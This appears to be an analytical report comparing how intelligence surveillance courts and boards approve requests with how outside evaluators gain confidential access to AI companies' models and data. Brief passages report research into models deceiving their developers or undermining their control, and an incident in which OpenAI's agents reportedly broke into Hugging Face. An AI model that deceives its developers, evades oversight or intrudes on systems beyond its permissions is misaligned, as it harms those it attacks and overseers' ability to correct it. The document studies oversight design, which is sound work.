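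Refusal rates also depend on how carefully applicants prepare their requests. Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* reports 159 Dutch refusals in 2024, or 3.6% of requests, and 206 in 2025. The TIB considers many of the 2025 refusals avoidable because the services had left out required information or failed to mention a safeguard. These made up just over a quarter of the refusals for the civilian service and about 15% for the military one. The board attributes them partly to the civilian service's decision to do less internal legal checking. These shares imply about 30 to 55 avoidable refusals in 2025, roughly as many as the total increase of 47 since 2024, although some of the 2024 refusals were presumably avoidable too. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the board became stricter.

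The closest comparison is in bulk collection. The British commissioners approved all 80 bulk warrants for interception, hacking and communications data that they considered in 2024, whereas the Dutch board refused several operations intended to gather bulk data. However, the Dutch board assesses proportionality itself, while the British commissioners review another official's assessment, and the quality of the requests may have differed.

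Countries also did not choose their designs at random. A parliament that distrusts its intelligence services may both create a powerful approval body and appoint sceptical people to it. The design would then seem to cause refusals that were due to the distrust. Individual cases are more informative than refusal rates because they show why an approver objected.

### Reasons, remarks and short approvals

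In 2006 a FISC judge approved the bulk collection of phone records with a sentence that nearly repeated the statute. In 2025 Canada's commissioner refused part of an authorisation largely because a minister had similarly restated the law. The domestic security service, CSIS, wanted permission for a new class of otherwise illegal acts. Canadian law absolutely prohibits some acts, including torture and causing bodily harm, and the commissioner held that the minister had to explain how these limits applied to the acts in question, not just repeat them. The minister had also not considered the effect on institutions such as universities and the press.

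The commissioner publishes his decisions with secret details removed, so outsiders can read why he objected. He also attaches remarks to his approvals, 33 of them in 2025, and checks later whether the agencies have acted on them. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, but he approved only one because the agency had not supplied information about an earlier breach of the rules. CSIS had to apply for a renewal in 2025, and by then its answers satisfied him. When the FISC received an inadequate answer about NSA searches that year, it approved the programme for the usual term and asked for another report.

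The commissioner approves the keeping of foreign datasets, not each search of them. But in 2025 he learned that some searches had returned results about Canadians, and he asked CSIS for details of the queries. He also asked what authority it had to run a search that it believed might produce such results. In one case he approved a renewal even though he observed that CSIS had searched the dataset so rarely in five years that it undermined the claim that the dataset was useful.

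A small caseload makes this kind of follow-up easier. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report* lists the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff working on reviews. That is about one for every three decisions a year, compared with one for every 300 requests at the Dutch board, which has about 15 full-time posts.

### What approvers can find out for themselves

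Despite that workload, the Dutch board sometimes notices what an application leaves out. In 2025 the military service asked for permission to hack but did not describe the specific technical risks. The board already knew of such risks and refused, because without a description neither it nor the minister could judge whether the operation was proportionate. The board does not say that its technical member noticed the omission, but a panel of three judges might well have missed it. The board presumably knew of the risks from its earlier work, which suggests that familiarity with an applicant can make an approver harder to satisfy.

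British approvers can draw on their own inspectors, who visit the agencies and the police. The FISC has no comparable inspectors. Before a commissioner decides whether an undercover police officer may stay in place beyond 12 months, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report. Yet the commissioners refused none of the 482 renewals of this kind between 2020 and 2024. Perhaps the police ended weak operations before an inspector arrived, or perhaps the inspectors had grown used to them.

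Technical advice in Britain comes from a panel of experts, who help the commissioners and join some inspections but do not vote on warrants.

Even these approvers depend on the government for documents. Canada's commissioner has no right to see confidential Cabinet papers, even if the minister relied on them. In 2023 the British foreign secretary withheld documents from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the first time a public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision, and the government released the documents in September 2024.

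### A new right to appeal against Dutch refusals

Since July 2024, a temporary Dutch law has allowed ministers to appeal some of the board's refusals to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The law also removed the need for the board's prior approval in some cases. Instead, a separate watchdog, the CTIVD, can make binding decisions on some of these cases during or after the surveillance.

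The Dutch government presents the law as an answer to the growing threat from states with offensive cyber programmes. In December 2025 ministers sent parliament a review of how the law was working, the *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025). Members of the D66 party replied, in a Tweede Kamer document, that they found no support for the minister's optimism in the watchdogs' findings. The board thinks it is too early to judge.

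Ministers had appealed once by the end of 2025, and they won. The Council of State found that the board had misunderstood how far the minister's permission extended and how the service would reduce the data it collected. These points became clear only during the appeal. The court annulled the refusal and told the board to rule again. So a strict approver can also be wrong, which is a good argument for allowing appeals. But only ministers have this new right, so the court can correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval. The FISC's Court of Review has much the same bias.

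The law has also made refusals more work. The board used to explain only the specific defect, but it now has to set out every legal aspect in full because a court may examine the ruling. A busy board might start approving borderline requests to save work, even without changing its view of the law, but there is no sign of this yet. In 2025 the board refused three of 70 requests under the temporary law (4.3%), close to its overall refusal rate. The services are also not using emergencies to avoid prior review more often. Urgent requests, which the board reviews only after the surveillance has begun, fell from 5.7% of the total in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025.

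The board has been accommodating in other ways. In one case it expected to have to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years. It feared that the operation would stop during an appeal, so it contacted the service and suggested submitting the request under the ordinary law. It approved that version at once and refused the other. The case appears in the statistics as a refusal, although the operation continued. This may have been a sensible response to the board's worries about national security, but the board was still helping an applicant find a lawful route, much as the FISC's staff do.

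Cable interception is a harder test of the board's independence. In its last two annual reports, the board expressed concern that this method intrudes on many people and has produced little useful intelligence. The services still added collection points and data streams in 2025, presumably with the board's approval. Because the board had published its concern, politicians could cite it. In *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)*, Van Houwelingen (2026) asked the interior minister whether he shared it and what he would do about it.

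The Dutch government appears to have decided to merge the board and the CTIVD into one overseer, under a law planned for 2028. Both bodies want this, partly because the people who approve surveillance would then see how the services carry it out. But the new overseer would have to inspect operations it had approved itself, and might be slow to admit a mistake.

### A privacy representative at Swedish hearings

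Sweden's privacy representative comes closest to the permanent special advocate that Chin proposes for the FISC. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, describes a representative who attends the hearing alongside the intelligence agency, can read the case file and may make statements. The representative must be or have been a judge or an attorney, and speaks for individuals' interests in general, not for any particular person. The Swedish court may decide without a representative only if a delay would severely compromise the purpose of the application.

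Whether this leads to more refusals is unknown. Försvarsunderrättelsedomstolen's *Årsredovisning avseende år 2025*, the court's annual report, puts the operational details in a classified annex. It shows that the court paid 320,000 kronor in salaries to people outside its four-person staff, less than a quarter of what its president earned. This sum probably covers the representatives and the part-time members, and if so, they can spend only a small part of their working time on the court. The representatives also cannot appeal, because the court's decisions are final.

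Sweden also limits what its agency can do without permission. Telecoms companies route cross-border traffic to agreed collection points, and a separate inspectorate gives the agency access only to the channels its permit covers. The NSA, by contrast, could run its alert list without anyone outside the NSA having to act. But the Swedish inspectorate controls access to cables, not individual searches, and it examines the search terms only afterwards.

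### The European Court's minimum requirements

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception in Sweden and the United Kingdom. It found that both countries had violated the right to private life, voting 15 to 2 in the Swedish case and unanimously in the British one. Agencies that intercept in bulk pick out messages with selectors, which are search terms such as a phone number or an email address.

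In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found three basic faults in Britain's older system of bulk interception. Ministers approved warrants without a judge or any other independent body, applications did not list the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to an individual did not need prior approval within the agency. Britain had already introduced Judicial Commissioners by the time of the judgment.

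Sweden's faults all concerned stages after the Foreign Intelligence Court's approval. The law had no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and did not require officials to consider privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. The inspectorate had conflicting roles, supervising the agency while also handling individuals' complaints, and it gave complainants no reasons for its decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the judges found the Swedish safeguards almost entirely persuasive.

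According to a separate opinion by judges of the European Court of Human Rights in the British case, the court now requires a body independent of the executive to authorise bulk interception at the outset, when its purpose and scope are being set. Selectors tied to an identifiable person, the most sensitive search terms, also need prior authorisation, but the agency can give it internally. The division is similar under the FBI's 2024 rule, which requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American. The warrant that a US district court required in Hasbajrami's case would go further.

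The European requirements are a minimum and do not settle which arrangement works best. They also include independent supervision after approval. The Swedish judgment cites a 2015 report in which the Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, used the FISC as an example of what can go wrong without such supervision. The commission considered it a problem that nobody independent checked whether the agencies followed the court's conditions. The NSA's alert list had broken one of those conditions for years.

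## Who approves queries in confidential AI oversight now

The approval bodies in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and Sweden decide what a government may do with private individuals' data. In AI oversight, the applicant is more often a small outside evaluator, and the approver is usually the company whose conduct the evaluator wants to check.

### Why overseers need answers from data they should not hold

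An overseer may want to know whether a model learned to deceive its developer during training, or whether people are using it to plan attacks. The answers are in the model's weights, its training records and its users' conversations, but there are good reasons not to give outsiders copies of these. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. Training records would help competitors. Conversations include details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and an overseer's copy would be one more that could leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mentions a publicly accessible DeepSeek database of over a million log entries, and hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations that became publicly searchable.

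Testing the finished model from outside avoids these risks, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a test of the final version could not have caught this. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everything its staff use the model for.

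Companies accept part of this argument. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

### Structured transparency

The general name for this aim is structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing predetermined standards about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

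Two problems make this difficult with ordinary records. Someone who receives a copy of a file can use it for anything, and one fact often comes bundled with others. For example, a driving licence that proves someone's age also reveals their address. The traditional solution is a trusted third party who sees everything and passes on only the answer. But that person could also misuse the data, so someone else has to oversee them.

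Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. Input privacy means that whoever processes the data cannot read it. Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work out the data from the answer. Input verification shows that the data came from the right source, and output verification shows that the computer ran the agreed calculation. The fifth part, flow governance, means that everyone with a legitimate say over the data has a guarantee that others will use it only as intended, which raises the question of who may change the rules.

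Cryptography and special hardware can handle much of the first four parts. They can also enforce a decision about governance, but people have to make that decision. For example, the same software could enforce a rule that lets the developer veto any question or one that gives the developer no veto. Trask and colleagues deliberately set aside which flows of information are desirable, because communities with different values will answer that differently.

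*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests dividing the authority to approve queries. Funding bodies or groups that protect vulnerable people could each hold a kind of key, and researchers could study an especially sensitive model only if several key holders agreed. No key holder could then approve a bad query alone, but any one of them could block a good query unless the rules required only a majority.

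### OpenMined's procedure and its pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has built software that lets people query data they cannot see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two pilots.

The Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, ran the first in 2023 with the French video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion uploaded a dataset to a secure server. For each video, the data included its title, its tags and how strongly the company's algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion gave the outside researchers mock data to write and test their code with. The researchers then submitted the code, the question of whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and an explanation of how the code would answer it. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data. The researchers received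 the result and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The procedure spared both sides a long legal review because the researchers never held the data. But only Dailymotion could refuse the query, and the answer was one a company would be happy to see published. The pilot shows that the software works, but not whether a company would approve a question with an embarrassing answer.

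In the second pilot, both parties had to approve any code before it ran. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, wanted to test an Anthropic model with biology questions without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic did not want the institute to have the model's weights. OpenMined put the questions and the weights into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The enclave issued certificates to prove that it ran only approved code, and the evaluation took under two hours.

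For this trial the two sides used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. Neither side risked exposing a secret, which makes a shared veto easier to agree on. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved but that the largest models will require much more engineering.

OpenMined is also developing a way for researchers to keep their code private, which would reduce the model owner's control over the questions. But the owner could then not check whether the code extracts more than it should. Somebody else would have to read the code, or the software would have to limit what any code could extract.

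In every deployment that Beers and Toner knew of, the owner of the model or data could refuse any question. They want legislation as a backstop, and point to a bill under which the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, would vet research projects. Social media companies would then have to provide internal data to the researchers whose projects it approved.

Better technology will not remove the need for somebody trustworthy to look at the data. Chiesa and colleagues studied checks that depend on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes 20 safety tests, but its structure is a trade secret. A buyer who wants to repeat even one test must submit the structure to the laboratory, and so must know it. They proved that no method can verify every claim of this kind while keeping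 the secret, even if checking takes far longer than the original work. The proof treats the test results as random, so some real cases may be easier. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the buyer can verify the claim by checking the signatures, without seeing the structure. But the laboratory still sees it, and everyone has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

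The best-known arrangements of 2026 mainly put people inside the AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

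An evaluator with this kind of access can presumably look up many things without asking permission each time. Anthropic's main control comes later, when METR wants to publish. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

METR had already worked under similar rules. Between February and March it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wrote private reports first, and each company then approved which non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the public report, the companies removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

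The agreement determines how narrow the redactions are. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know that material is missing and roughly how much it matters, which is more than they can usually learn from the blacked-out passages in a FISC opinion.

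The same assessment shows how much the wording of an answer can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was consistent with its own estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. They learned otherwise because an outsider had read the private version and was free to publish the comparison.

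A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection is the most serious for approving queries. A bank cannot remove its supervisor for asking an unwelcome question, but Anthropic's arrangement depends on its own commitment. Withdrawing access after public promises would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would.

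### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company named four outside assessors, each with a defined task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR examines misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

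Transluce has published its terms in the most useful detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. They start with access to a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts, and OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

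A refusal at OpenAI will at least appear in Transluce's report. This is an unusual rule and a good one. OpenMined's basic procedure doesn't require anyone to announce a refusal. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but not of OpenAI as a whole.

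OpenAI also controls part of what Transluce publishes. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives the full text. But risks from internal models are a main reason for putting evaluators inside a company, so the public will not see some of the most important findings.

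Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined.

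Critics object most to the limits on access. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that outsiders discover their blind spots by interviewing staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

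The complaint is well founded, because people can only ask about records they know exist. An assessor who may read only selected tests, and needs permission to see more, is less likely to discover something like the NSA's alert list or the FBI's participants filter. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but he also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit these assessors.

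### The federal review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the NSA to design a framework for reviewing advanced models, with developers giving the government access for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) confirms that in September the administration was still declining to publish it.

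The review is formally voluntary, since the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". De Mooy doubts that companies feel free to refuse. While the group was drafting the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. She suspects that companies comply because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

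De Mooy accepts that the government has reason to test models with strong hacking abilities before their public release. She objects that nobody outside knows which models the review covers, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out, or how a developer could appeal. She cites export controls on encryption as a better approach. For decades the government published the technical thresholds so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. The same split seems possible for AI review. An adversary would learn very little from the number of models reviewed and the outcomes.

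The secrecy goes further than the FISC's, since that court works under a published statute and releases yearly totals. The administration has reportedly also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

Developers can sometimes turn down a government altogether. Ruberry reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute with which it had tried out OpenMined's enclave. The shared veto in that pilot covered every calculation, but the company could still decide whether to allow any calculations at all.

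### One query under three approvers

An evaluator might ask a developer how many user conversations from October its safety filter flagged for seeking help with biological weapons. The filter is a program that scores each conversation and flags those above a certain score. The developer already holds the conversations, so of the three things the court approves, only the rules for queries and the individual query are in dispute.

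The answer is a single number that reveals nobody's words, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 50 of 100 million conversations really sought such help. If the filter catches all 50 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it flags about 10,050. More than 99% of these would be false alarms, from people such as biology students and novelists. To learn how many are real, the evaluator needs a second query, in which a trained reader checks a random sample of the flagged conversations. A sample of 200 would contain about one genuine request, so the estimate would still be rough.

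Two harmless answers can also be harmful in combination. If the evaluator asks for the total and then for the total without one small college, a difference of one reveals that somebody at that college has triggered the filter. An approver who considers each request separately would miss this, so she needs a record of earlier answers or a rule that adds a little random noise to every count.

Only the first of the following three regimes exists for queries of this kind. The other two extend arrangements or proposals from elsewhere.

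| Approver | What it sees before deciding | Who can contest a refusal | Who can contest an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The question, usually the code, the conversations and, if it wishes, the answer | The evaluator, if its contract allows this | Nobody outside the company |
| Government body | The question and whatever the developer hands over | Nobody, under any published rule | The developer, by refusing to take part |
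| Independent panel | The question, the code, earlier queries and both sides' arguments, but not the conversations | The evaluator, if the law provides an appeal | The developer, and a privacy representative if there is one |

The developer knows the data best, so it can spot a query that would expose a customer and explain that most flags are false alarms. But it can also run the code privately, see the figure of 10,050, and worry about bad publicity. It might then refuse the query, or agree to count only the conversations its own staff had confirmed, which could be a dozen. Privacy would be a poor excuse for refusing to release a single total. Beers and Toner argue that, with the new tools, owners can no longer treat privacy, security or trade secrets as conclusive reasons to refuse. Under terms like Transluce's, the evaluator could publish the refusal and complain to the board's committee.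 Under OpenMined's basic procedure, the developer's decision would be final. In either case, the users would probably never hear of the query.

A government body could put the same question to every developer and compare the answers. It might also know from intelligence which details would help an attacker, such as the kinds of request that the filter misses. But the June order concerns access to models, and nothing published extends it to users' conversations. If the NSA-led group did gain that power, it would approve its own questions, as FBI supervisors approve their agents' searches. The obvious next question would be who wrote the 50 genuine requests. That question would be a search for suspects rather than a request for a statistic, and US law normally requires a subpoena or court order for such a search. Under a secret framework, the public would not learn the count and could not check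 whether the group kept the two kinds of question separate.

An independent panel would have no stake in the count. Like the Dutch board, it might include a technical expert, who could ask what score triggers a flag and how often the filter is wrong. A privacy representative like Sweden's could speak for the users. The panel could approve the count without reading any conversations, and an enclave could certify that the approved code had run.

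The certificate would not prove the developer had loaded all of October's conversations. If the developer left out its business customers, or the models its staff use, the code would count correctly but on incomplete data. Beers and Toner mention future safeguards against owners who delete records before an audit. Until those exist, the panel would need inspectors who can examine how the developer stores and selects its data. It would also need someone to read the sample of flagged conversations and sign the verdicts, as the laboratory does in the example of the secret molecule. That reader would see users' private messages, so the panel would have to choose someone the developer, the evaluator and the users could all trust.

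## Whether AI query approvers would become deferential

Even a panel that everyone trusts at first may become less strict after years of dealing with the same few companies. No published study appears to compare the FISC directly with people who approve queries for AI oversight. The closest proposal, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, recommends the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for supervising the government's own AI, but that board investigates and reports rather than approving queries. Predictions about AI approvers are therefore mostly inferred from the court's experience.

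The parties also differ. At the FISC, the government both makes the request and supplies the facts, whereas in AI oversight the evaluator makes the request and the developer, which usually has more power, holds the data. An approver could become too ready to grant evaluators' queries at users' expense, or to accept a developer's reasons for refusing them.

### Hearing one side

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argued in 2013 that the FISC was vulnerable to capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of those they oversee. She said any group that meets in secret and hears from only one constituency is "subject to capture and bias" (Klein, 2013, *Chief Justice Roberts Is Awesome Power Behind FISA Court*).

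One-sided hearings could lead to deference because nobody points out the applicant's mistakes and because regular contact may make judges sympathetic to the applicant. *What Went Wrong With the FISA Court* (Goitein and Patel 2015) concentrates on the mistakes, arguing that judges who hear one side are more likely to misread the law. James Carr, a former FISC judge, made a more modest claim. He wrote that an opposing lawyer would have made the court develop its reasons more fully, even if the government still won nearly every case (quoted in The World 2013). The 2006 phone records order supports his claim, since it addressed relevance in a single sentence.

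Review can be hasty even in a court that is not secret and has no single regular applicant. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge who approved the forced entry into Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville in 2020 signed five such warrants within twelve minutes.

There is less evidence that contact makes judges sympathetic. A FISC judge serves about one week in eleven, or about 33 weeks over a full seven-year term, and hears contested cases the rest of the time. A full-time AI approver would serve that many weeks in under eight months. If familiarity does cause deference, AI approvers would be at greater risk of becoming deferential than the judges are.

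A panel that hears both the evaluator and the developer avoids much of the problem. But if the two agree, for example on a query that would let the evaluator read users' private messages, the panel hears only one side and would most need someone to speak for the users.

### Relying on the applicant's facts

An opponent is little help if nobody outside the government can check the facts. Many of the outside lawyers Chin interviewed doubted that they could contribute much when applications depend on facts, because they and the judges don't have the investigators' files and must accept the government's statements without checking them.

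AI oversight has the same weakness, but the facts come mainly from the developer. If a panel asks whether a dataset contains all of October's conversations, only the developer may know. An inspector could test the answer by using ordinary accounts to hold 100 invented conversations with the chatbot, each containing the same made-up word. An approved query would then count the conversations in the dataset that contain the word. If it found 60, then 40 of the test conversations were missing. The test works only if the developer cannot identify the inspector's accounts, and it would not cover models that only the company's staff can use.

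### Unequal blame for mistakes

Suppose an approver thinks a request has probability p of being justified. She expects blame A if she approves an unjustified request and blame R if she refuses a justified one. Her expected blame is therefore (1 − p) × A for approving and p × R for refusing. If she wants only to avoid blame, she approves whenever p is greater than A / (A + R). If both mistakes would bring equal blame, she approves any request that is more than 50% likely to be justified. If a wrong refusal would bring nine times as much blame as a wrong approval, she approves any request that is more than 10% likely to be justified.

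A FISC judge who wrongly refuses a request may later learn of an attack, while the target of a wrongly approved wiretap seldom finds out. That should push judges toward approval, although as federal judges with life tenure they have less to fear than most officials. This is an inference from their incentives, and researchers have not measured the effect at the court.

The incentives in AI oversight would depend on who approves the query.

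| Approver | Likely consequence of a wrong approval | Likely consequence of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customers complain about exposed messages, or the answer embarrasses the company | The evaluator objects, publicly if its contract allows |
| Government body | Users probably never hear of it | Critics blame the body if the model later causes harm |
| Independent panel | The developer or its users blame the panel for a leak | A danger goes unnoticed, and few people know about the refused query |

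A government body would therefore have incentives like the court's, but a developer or an independent panel might refuse too much. Reviewing a sample of both refusals and approvals would reveal both kinds of mistake. An approver can also make mistakes less harmful by allowing a narrower query, such as one that returns a count of messages instead of the messages themselves.

### Secret precedent

Goitein and Patel describe the FISC's judges as working in an "echo chamber", where they can repeat one another's misreadings of the law. Ordinary courts have two levels of appeal, and the Supreme Court often waits until several lower courts have considered a question. Higher courts seldom review a mistaken approval by the FISC, and other courts seldom consider the same question.

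The same could happen under the confidentiality agreements that cover AI evaluations. A panel might let an evaluator read 200 flagged conversations in January because the sample is small. The evaluator might then cite that decision in June to request 2,000, and request 20,000 the following year. Each request would resemble the last, much as the expanded internet metadata programme of 2010 resembled the programme the court had already approved. The deference caused by secret precedent gets worse as decisions accumulate, whereas one-sided hearings can make an approver deferential from the first day.

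If the panel published each question it approved and its reasons, outsiders could challenge those reasons even if the answer stayed secret. The panel could also let its precedents expire after a year, so that an evaluator who wanted 20,000 conversations would have to justify that number afresh.

### Like-minded appointees

Klein wrote in 2013 that Chief Justice John Roberts had chosen all eleven FISC judges, only one of them a Democrat. Julian Sanchez, a privacy scholar at the Cato Institute, told him there was a "real possibility" that such judges would "become more extreme over time", even if their initial bias was mild. The argument rests on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already lean when they discuss a question among themselves. Klein supported it with the law professor Cass Sunstein's finding that judges are more ideologically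 rigid when they sit with colleagues from their own party and more moderate when they sit with colleagues from the other. Klein himself called polarisation at the court "almost a certainty".

The claim about polarisation was too strong. FISC judges usually rule alone, so they have fewer chances to push one another toward an extreme, though they do read each other's opinions. Polarisation should also move the court steadily in one direction, but its released opinions include strict rulings issued long after the most permissive ones.

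The argument applies better to an AI panel whose members deliberate together. According to a Cato Institute article, AI companies and lawmakers have backed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brings the securities industry's expertise into regulation under federal oversight. A query panel would likewise need expertise from the AI industry. But if the industry chose every member, they might all start with the same assumption, such as that a leak of trade secrets is worse than an unanswered safety question.

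Having several parties choose the members would help prevent deference. Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the chief judges of the regional appeals courts each choose one FISC judge. For an AI panel, developers, safety researchers and privacy groups could each choose some of the members.

### Approving programmes instead of single requests

James Robertson, who served on the FISC from 2002 to 2005, said that the court's review of whole surveillance programmes "is not adjudication, it is approval". Goitein and Patel quote him to support their argument that a judge who examines only a set of rules can establish that some uses of them would be lawful, but not that every use will be. Under the NSA's 2009 targeting rules, for example, analysts had to judge from "the totality of the circumstances" whether somebody was a foreigner abroad. The judge who approved the rules could not know what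 an analyst would conclude about a particular person.

In his foreword to their report, Robertson praises the judges and blames the law for expanding their role. If he is right, appointing different judges would change little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) notes that the court has never rejected a Section 702 certification outright, although it has made agencies amend their rules before it approved one.

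Evaluators placed inside AI companies also receive approval for a range of work at once. This is sensible, because an evaluator who needed permission to open each file would learn very little. But the risk to users varies greatly within that range. A panel could give general approval to queries that return only totals and require separate approval for any query that returns messages or singles out a person.

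### The case against the analogy

Unlike the target of a wiretap application, an AI developer would know about the evaluator's query. It would also understand the data better than anyone else and have lawyers to contest the query. Such a challenge can succeed, as it did in 2022 when a provider won changes to its Section 702 instructions. A panel that heard arguments from both the evaluator and the developer would be more like an ordinary court than like the FISC.

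An AI panel could also approve something much more exact than a surveillance rule. Under such a rule, thousands of analysts may disagree about whether a search is "reasonably likely" to return foreign intelligence. An AI panel can read the evaluator's code, test it on mock data, and approve only that version. The computer can check the code's digital fingerprint before running it, so changing even one character would require a new approval.

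Software can also enforce the panel's decision. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptographic limits can prevent forbidden uses of data without relying on the threat of legal punishment. The NSA could run its alert list and the FBI could run its filter because their systems let staff use the data without the required approval. If staff could have reached the data only through software that required approval and recorded each query, neither tool could have run unnoticed for years.

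The worst known problems with queries under the court's oversight arose mainly because people searched without the required approval or misapplied a vague standard. Good software could prevent many such violations.

### Absent users and undefined queries

A developer's lawyers represent only the developer. Goitein and Patel make the same point about telecommunications companies, which have no obligation to act for the people under surveillance. They report that no phone company had challenged an order under the bulk records programme before Snowden's leaks, although the companies knew about the orders and could afford lawyers.

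AI developers have more reason to resist, because an evaluator investigates the company itself and not just its customers. But they would mainly defend their secrets and reputation. A developer might fight a harmless query that counts dangerous requests and accept a more intrusive one that made it look good. If the government is asking, a developer may not resist at all. De Mooy suspects this has happened with the federal review of new models.

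What a query does can vary even when the code stays the same. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the rules for US-person queries take effect when an analyst enters an identifier, whereas a language model searches by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model may pick out someone whose name no one entered and whose messages never contain the word "protest". The model can also write further searches itself.

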